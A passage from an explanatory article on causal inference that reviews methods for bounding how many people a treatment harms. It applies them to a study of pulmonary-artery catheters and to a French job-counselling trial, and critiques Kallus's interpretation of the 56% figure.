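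They argue for a positive correlation on the grounds that a patient in good general health tends to do better under either treatment. This is reasonable for many treatments, but the assumption has to hold among people with the same covariates. The more those covariates reveal about patients' health, the less unexplained variation in health remains to produce a positive correlation. The assumption also excludes treatments that help some patients through a mechanism that harms others. Mueller and Pearl deduce that the drug in their example harms 21% of men, whereas a correlation of zero or more would limit that share to 11%.

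Wu and colleagues apply the method to 5,735 critically ill patients, 2,184 of whom had a catheter inserted into the pulmonary artery within a day of entering intensive care. Catheters weren't assigned at random, so the analysis assumes that 72 recorded characteristics account for how doctors chose which patients received one. The catheter lowered 30-day survival by an estimated 5.5 percentage points. The sharp bounds on the share of patients harmed are 7.4% and 29.0%. Assuming a non-negative correlation lowers the upper bound to 20.7%, but the lower bound is above zero even without that assumption.

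Wu and colleagues' other medical example of harm behind a favourable average, the sepsis drug Xigris, is less convincing because the average benefit did not hold up. In a trial with 1,690 patients, the drug cut deaths within 28 days from 31% to 25%. Regulators approved it, another analysis found more serious bleeding, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 2011. The title of the regulator's notice that Wu and colleagues cite gives the reason for the withdrawal as a "failure to show a survival benefit".

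Wu and Mao (2025), in *The Promises of Multiple Experiments*, replace the assumption about correlation with one about similarity between experiments. They assume that people who would succeed without the treatment have the same chance of succeeding with it in every experiment, and likewise for people who would fail without it. Suppose that in one city the success rate is 50% without the treatment and 55% with it, and in another the rates are 70% and 69%. Each city gives one equation for the two unknown chances, and solving them gives 90% for people who would succeed without the treatment and 20% for the rest. Under this assumption, the treatment harms exactly 5% of people in the first city and 7% in the second.

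Data can sometimes refute this assumption. If we applied it to groups A and B, for instance, one of the "chances" would come out at 240%. But plausible numbers do not prove the assumption right, since the cities could differ in how people respond and still produce them.

### Choosing whom to treat

Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, instead leave the bounds wide and ask what a cautious decision maker should do. They let a loss count for more than an equal gain and make no assumption about how a person's outcomes with and without treatment are related. In group A, the possibilities range from 20% gaining and nobody losing to 40% gaining and 20% losing. A decision maker who insists on doing no worse than the status quo, even in the worst case, will treat the group only if a loss counts for at most twice as much as a gain. One who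 minimizes the largest possible regret (the shortfall from the best decision given the true FNA) will treat it if a loss counts for up to three times as much. Ben-Michael and colleagues also studied the catheter patients and found that the recommended treatment rules varied substantially with the weights and the policy used for comparison.

A decision maker may prefer to set a cap on harm. Wu, Jiang and Luo (2025), in *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates*, look for the rule with the highest success rate among those that harm no more than, say, 5% of the population. They show that the best rule treats people if the share who gain in their covariate group exceeds a certain multiple of the share who lose. A stricter cap means a higher multiple, so a cap is another way to give losses extra weight. To estimate the harm, they assume either that the two outcomes are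 independent given the covariates or that experts can set a lower limit on the correlation. They also offer a version that needs neither assumption because it uses the sharp upper bound on harm.

In the two-group example, treating all of group A could harm up to 10% of the population, so a 5% cap on worst-case harm would let the manager treat only half of the group. If we assume independence, the estimated harm is 6%, and the manager could treat five sixths. Nothing in the records distinguishes the members of group A, so the manager would have to choose by lot. This is hard to justify to those who lose the draw, because each would have wanted the change.

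Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, extend the cap to several treatments and to populations that already receive a mixture of them. They rank groups by the average gain from switching to the group's best treatment, divided by the worst-case harm. In their example, the best treatment raises one group's success rate from 15% to 65% and another's from 55% to 95%. The first group gains more on average, but up to 15% of its members could be harmed, compared with 5% in the second, so the second group ranks higher. It still ranks higher if the analyst assumes a non-negative correlation.

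A drawback of this kind of ranking is that a policy that limits worst-case harm will tend to put people with uninformative records last. If a group's success rate rises from 75% to 95%, the treatment can make at most 5% of its members worse off. In a group whose rate rises from 40% to 60%, that share could be as high as 40%. Both groups gain 20 points, and there is no evidence that the treatment harms anyone in either. The second group ranks lower only because its members' outcomes are harder to predict.

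Two other 2026 papers adapt the idea to more complicated settings. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) divides the FNA into harm a treatment does directly and harm it does through an intermediate step, which a designer might be able to change. The data still do not determine the harm exactly, and the paper treats how much harm to allow as a value judgement that depends on the application. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with sequences of decisions. It estimates the harm from each recorded decision, subtracts a penalty for it from the outcome, and learns a policy from the adjusted data.

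All these rules depend on estimates, so a cap that holds in theory may fail in a small sample. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, solve this problem for randomized experiments with yes-or-no outcomes. Their method keeps the probability of treating and harming the next person below a chosen level at any sample size, even if the model of outcomes is wrong. It requires that the next person come from the same population as the participants. It makes no assumption about how a person's outcomes with and without treatment are related, so it must guard against the worst case the bounds allow.

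The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because it counts harm as a share of everyone rather than of those treated. Jin and Egami note that a policy could meet a 5% limit by treating a random 5% of people. That policy would meet the limit even if the treatment harmed all of them.

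## Estimating the bounds, and what the French job-counselling study shows

The bounds depend on unknown functions, such as τ(X) and the success rates with and without the change. When the covariates define two large groups, the analyst can measure each group's success rates directly. With a dozen or more covariates, hardly any two people have the same X, so the analyst has to use predictions from a statistical or machine-learning model.

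### Why the lowest predictions mislead

Kallus warns that the plug-in approach can greatly exaggerate harm. This approach estimates the CATE-CVaR at 10% by predicting everyone's effect and averaging the lowest tenth of the predictions. Every prediction contains some error, so the lowest tenth will include many people whose predictions are too low.

Suppose that a change has an average effect of zero in every covariate group, and that the prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The lowest tenth of the predictions then average −8.8 points. Estimating the lower bound on the FNA by averaging the negative predictions, with positive ones counted as zero, would likewise suggest that the change harms at least 2% of people, even though the data are consistent with no harm at all.

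The plug-in approach also produces confidence intervals that are too narrow, because it treats the predictions as the true effects. Predicting only for people whose data the model has not seen doesn't solve the problem, since the analyst still averages the lowest predictions.

### A correction that uses the outcomes

Kallus's solution in both papers is to use the predicted effects only to select people, and then to estimate the average effect on those people from their actual outcomes. Each participant gets a score:

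With the treatment: Γ = D + (Y − μ̂(X, 1)) / e(X)

Without it: Γ = D − (Y − μ̂(X, 0)) / (1 − e(X))

Here Y is the observed outcome, e(X) is the propensity score, μ̂(X, 1) and μ̂(X, 0) are the fitted success rates with and without the treatment, and D is μ̂(X, 1) − μ̂(X, 0). If a coin toss assigns treatment and μ̂ is set to zero, the score is +2 for a treated person who succeeds, −2 for an untreated person who succeeds, and zero for anyone who fails. In group B from the earlier sections, 40% succeed with the change and 50% without it, so the average score is 0.5 × 0.4 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = −0.1, which is the correct average effect. Good estimates of the success rates make the scores less noisy, because the formula scales up only the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes.

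The procedure is nearly the same for both measures of harm.

1. Divide the participants at random into several parts. (Kallus's simulation uses five.)
2. Set one part aside and use the others to fit the success rates, τ(X) and, if it is unknown, the propensity score.
3. Select people from the part set aside. For the CATE-CVaR, select those whose predicted effect is at or below β, the α-quantile of the predictions. For the lower bound on the FNA, select those whose predicted effect is zero or negative.
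4. Calculate a contribution for each person in that part. For the CATE-CVaR, it is β + (Γ − β)/α for those selected and β for the others. For the lower bound on the FNA, it is −Γ for those selected and zero for the others.
5. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average all the contributions. Their standard deviation divided by √n is the standard error, and the average plus or minus 1.645 standard errors is a 90% confidence interval.

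If step 3 selects exactly an α share of people, the estimated CATE-CVaR is their average score. For the upper bound on the FNA, each covariate group contributes the smaller of its success rate without the change and its failure rate with the change. The failure rate is smaller when the success rates with and without the change add up to more than 100%, so the analyst fits their sum to decide which rate to use.

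Kallus recommends fitting τ(X) directly instead of subtracting one fitted success rate from the other. Many characteristics help predict outcomes, but few alter the effect of a treatment. Errors in the two fitted rates can easily exceed a small difference between them.

### What happens when the models are wrong

In an experiment the propensity score is known, so the average score in any selected group is correct however inaccurate the fitted success rates are. When the propensity score is unknown, the error in the average score depends on the product of the errors in the propensity score and the success rates, so it vanishes if either is correct. Statisticians call this double robustness. Both of Kallus's methods have this property as long as the functions that decide the selection are fitted correctly in the limit.

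Small errors in estimating τ(X) have little effect on the result, because the people they cause the analyst to include or leave out wrongly have effects close to the threshold. If no prediction is off by more than ε, everyone misplaced is within about ε of the threshold. When effects are spread smoothly, the share of such people is also proportional to ε, so the total error is proportional to ε². The result can therefore be accurate even if the predictions converge much more slowly than a sample average, as they often do with flexible machine-learning methods. This argument requires a "margin condition", which limits how many people can be very close to the threshold.

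In an experiment, large errors in τ(X) can loosen the bounds but can't make them invalid. The CATE-CVaR is the lowest average effect in any covariate-defined group of a given size, so a group chosen with a wrong τ(X) can't have a lower true average. In the two-group example, the worst-affected half of the population is group B, with an average effect of −0.10. A useless model that selected half of each group would give +0.05, which is still a valid upper bound on treatment effect risk, though a weak one. Kallus calls this property double validity and credits earlier work on unmeasured confounding with discovering it. This property lets an analyst use a simple linear model of τ(X) that is probably wrong.

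The bounds on the FNA have the same property. The lower bound is the largest net loss in any covariate-defined group, as a share of the whole population. If a poor model selects four fifths of group B and one fifth of group A, the estimate falls from 5% to 2%. For the upper bound, a wrong sum of success rates makes the analyst count the larger of two valid limits, which for group A would raise the bound from 35% to 55%. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus's explanation of the theorem mistakenly pairs errors in τ(X) with the upper bound and errors in the sum with the lower one, but the theorem itself pairs them correctly.

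Double validity still requires either the propensity score or the success rates to be right, so it gives little assurance in an observational study where both could be wrong. It also applies only to the estimate and not to the confidence interval, since Kallus's theorems on confidence intervals assume that the fitted τ(X) approaches the true one.

### The simulation

Kallus tests the FNA method on simulated people with seven covariates. Whether the treatment helps, harms or makes no difference depends partly on whether the number of positive values among five of the covariates is odd or even. This rule is hard to learn because knowing four of the five signs doesn't help predict whether that number is odd or even. The probability of treatment also varies, from about 32% to 68%, and the method has to estimate it.

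One setting controls how well the covariates predict outcomes. At the value used for the repeated runs, each person's success rate under each option is either about 95% or about 5%, so the true bounds are about 22.6% and 27.4%. A model that failed to find the rule would predict rates near 50% for everyone, which would put the plug-in bounds close to zero and 50%. The corrected method would also give loose bounds then, since it would have no good way to select people.

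Kallus fits random forests to samples of up to 12,800 people, with 100 repetitions. The plug-in estimator uses the same fitted success rates. The paper plots the size of the errors and how often the 95% intervals contain the true bounds, but doesn't discuss either result. With 100 repetitions, the measured coverage of a correct 95% interval would be uncertain by about four percentage points.

### Confidence limits that do not depend on the model

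*Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (Ji, Lei and Spector, 2023) provides confidence limits that remain valid in large randomized experiments even when the outcome model is completely wrong. Ji, Lei and Spector look for one function of Y(0) and another of Y(1) whose sum never exceeds the quantity of interest, whatever the pair of outcomes. The average of that sum is then a lower bound, which an experiment can estimate because each function involves only one potential outcome.

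For the FNA, one such pair is Y(0) and −Y(1). Their sum is 1 for a person who succeeds only without the change, and 0 or −1 for everyone else, so its average can't exceed the share of people harmed. Setting both functions to zero also gives a valid bound. Part of the data is used to choose a pair for each covariate value, and the rest is used to estimate the average. Using the first pair wherever the predicted effect is negative, and zeros elsewhere, gives Kallus's lower bound. A bad model leads to a poor choice of functions, but every permitted choice gives a valid bound. Ji and colleagues need a margin condition to show that their bounds are tight, but not to show that they are valid.

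An analyst can also try several models or sets of covariates and keep the best bound. Picking the best of many estimates normally makes the result look stronger than it is. To correct for this, the analyst multiplies each person's deviation from the average by a random number, using the same numbers for every candidate bound, and records the largest standardized result. Repeating this many times shows how large the best result could be by luck alone, and the confidence limit allows for that.

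Their method also handles numerical outcomes, whereas *What's the Harm?* develops its estimation method only for yes-or-no outcomes. In three applications, it narrowed the estimated bounds and confidence intervals without extra assumptions about how people respond. The protection is weaker in observational studies, where the propensity score is unknown and validity may depend on the outcome model.

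Semenova (2023), in *Debiased Machine Learning of Aggregated Intersection Bounds and Other Causal Parameters*, studies a more general problem, in which each covariate group has several valid bounds and the analyst wants the average of the tightest ones. The upper bound on the FNA has this form. Semenova's method tolerates small mistakes about which bound is tightest, for much the same reason that Kallus's method tolerates small errors near the threshold. According to Ji and colleagues, Semenova's method requires discrete outcomes and a model that becomes accurate for every kind of person. Their own method needs the model to be accurate only on average, and only to make the bounds tight.

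### The French experiment

Kallus applies both methods to a large randomized trial that Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Marc Gurgand reported in 2014. The trial compared three kinds of help for unemployed people in France: standard services, intensive counselling by a public agency, and a similar programme run by private firms. Some people declined the counselling, so the comparison measures the effect of offering a programme rather than completing it.

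Kallus imagines a policymaker considering a switch from the private programme to the public one. The outcome is whether a person finds work within six months. The ATE is +1.22 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.35 to 2.8. This is a 4.9% relative increase, so about 25% of people find work under the private programme and 26% under the public one. The policymaker might well approve the switch, especially if it saved money.

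The covariates include age, education, work experience, target salary, number of children, national origin, region and the reason for unemployment. Kallus fits τ(X) with a linear regression and estimates the CATE-CVaR at every share from 1% to 100%. The estimate is negative, at 90% confidence, for a group containing 56% of job seekers. The plug-in approach gives much lower values and much narrower intervals, as the theory predicts, although nobody knows the true values in real data.

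With only four covariates (age, dropping out of high school, African origin and living in the Paris region), the analysis detects no significant risk. Fewer covariates can only weaken the bound, so this doesn't contradict the other result, but a policymaker who had recorded only those four would not have detected the risk. An analyst who tried many sets of covariates and reported the most alarming result would need a correction like that of Ji and colleagues. Kallus avoided this problem by taking the full list from a table in the original study.

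### What the 56% means

The 56% figure is the size of a group whose average effect is negative, and most people in that group may be unaffected. The figure therefore does not support Kallus's conclusion that the switch could "materially, negatively impact a large portion of the population".

The switch can harm only people who would find work under the private programme, so it can harm at most about 25% of job seekers. It would reach that limit only if nobody would find work under both programmes. If people who would do well under one programme are no less likely to do well under the other, the limit falls to about 18%. The true share could also be very small. Suppose the switch prevents 2% of job seekers from finding work and helps 3.2% find it, and the group of 56% includes everyone harmed and slightly fewer people who are helped. The group's average effect is then negative, although 98%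 of all job seekers are not harmed.

In an endnote, Kallus comes close to noticing the problem when he points out that at most about half of the population can be worse off if the ATE is positive. He then suggests that the ATE might be negative, since its interval includes zero. But for 56% of people to be worse off, the ATE would have to be −12 points or lower, which is far outside the interval.

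The confidence attached to the figure is also overstated. Kallus's intervals are pointwise, meaning that each has 90% coverage for a share chosen in advance. Picking the largest share with a clearly negative result involves searching across many intervals, which makes a false finding more likely. The estimates for neighbouring shares are closely related, so the problem is smaller than it would be with a hundred independent tests. Kallus mentions that an analyst could construct intervals that hold for all shares at once, but the published figures don't use them. Another solution would be to fix a starting share in advance, test larger shares in order, and stop at the first one that isn't clearly negative.

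The result is still useful to a policymaker. If the average effect on 56% of people is zero or negative, the other 44% must gain at least 2.8 points on average for the ATE to be 1.22. A policymaker could therefore look for a way to offer the public programme to the people it helps and keep the private one for the rest.

Kallus also estimates lower bounds on the average effect among the worst-affected people. If the outcomes under the two programmes are perfectly correlated given the covariates, the lower bound is very close to the CATE-CVaR. But a perfect correlation is impossible wherever the switch changes the success rate, as in group A, so this closeness doesn't show that little harm remains hidden.

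### How many job seekers lose

*What's the Harm?* estimates bounds on the FNA for switches in both directions between each pair of programmes. Without covariates, the lower bound is zero for three of the six switches: from standard services to either kind of counselling, and from private to public counselling. With covariates, all three lower bounds and their lower confidence limits are above zero. Each of these three switches would therefore leave some people without a job they would otherwise have found, even though it does not reduce employment on average.

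Kallus plots the bounds without listing their values. The lower bounds are at most about 6%, and the upper bounds are between about 22% and 26%. The covariates do little to reduce the upper bounds, because they can do so only by identifying people whose success rates under the two programmes add up to more than 100%. Such people are rare when the average rates are about 25%.

Even if everyone got whichever of two programmes had the better average outcome for people with the same covariates, up to about 20–23% might have found work only under the other programme.

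Kallus notes that these figures describe the people in the study, who may differ from those a policy would affect. If the recorded covariates explain the difference, an analyst can correct for it by giving more weight to the kinds of people the study under-represents. Otherwise, the bounds must be wider. The outcome may also fail to measure what matters. Finding any job within six months counts as a success here, so someone who moves from a good job to a bad one does not count as worse off.

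Both papers also assume that one person's treatment does not affect anyone else's outcome, and Kallus leaves the alternative to future work. The assumption is doubtful for job counselling, because people who get better help may take jobs that others would have found. A trial that compares individuals in the same labour market would count the gains to those who got better help as a benefit of the programme, but could miss the losses to the others.
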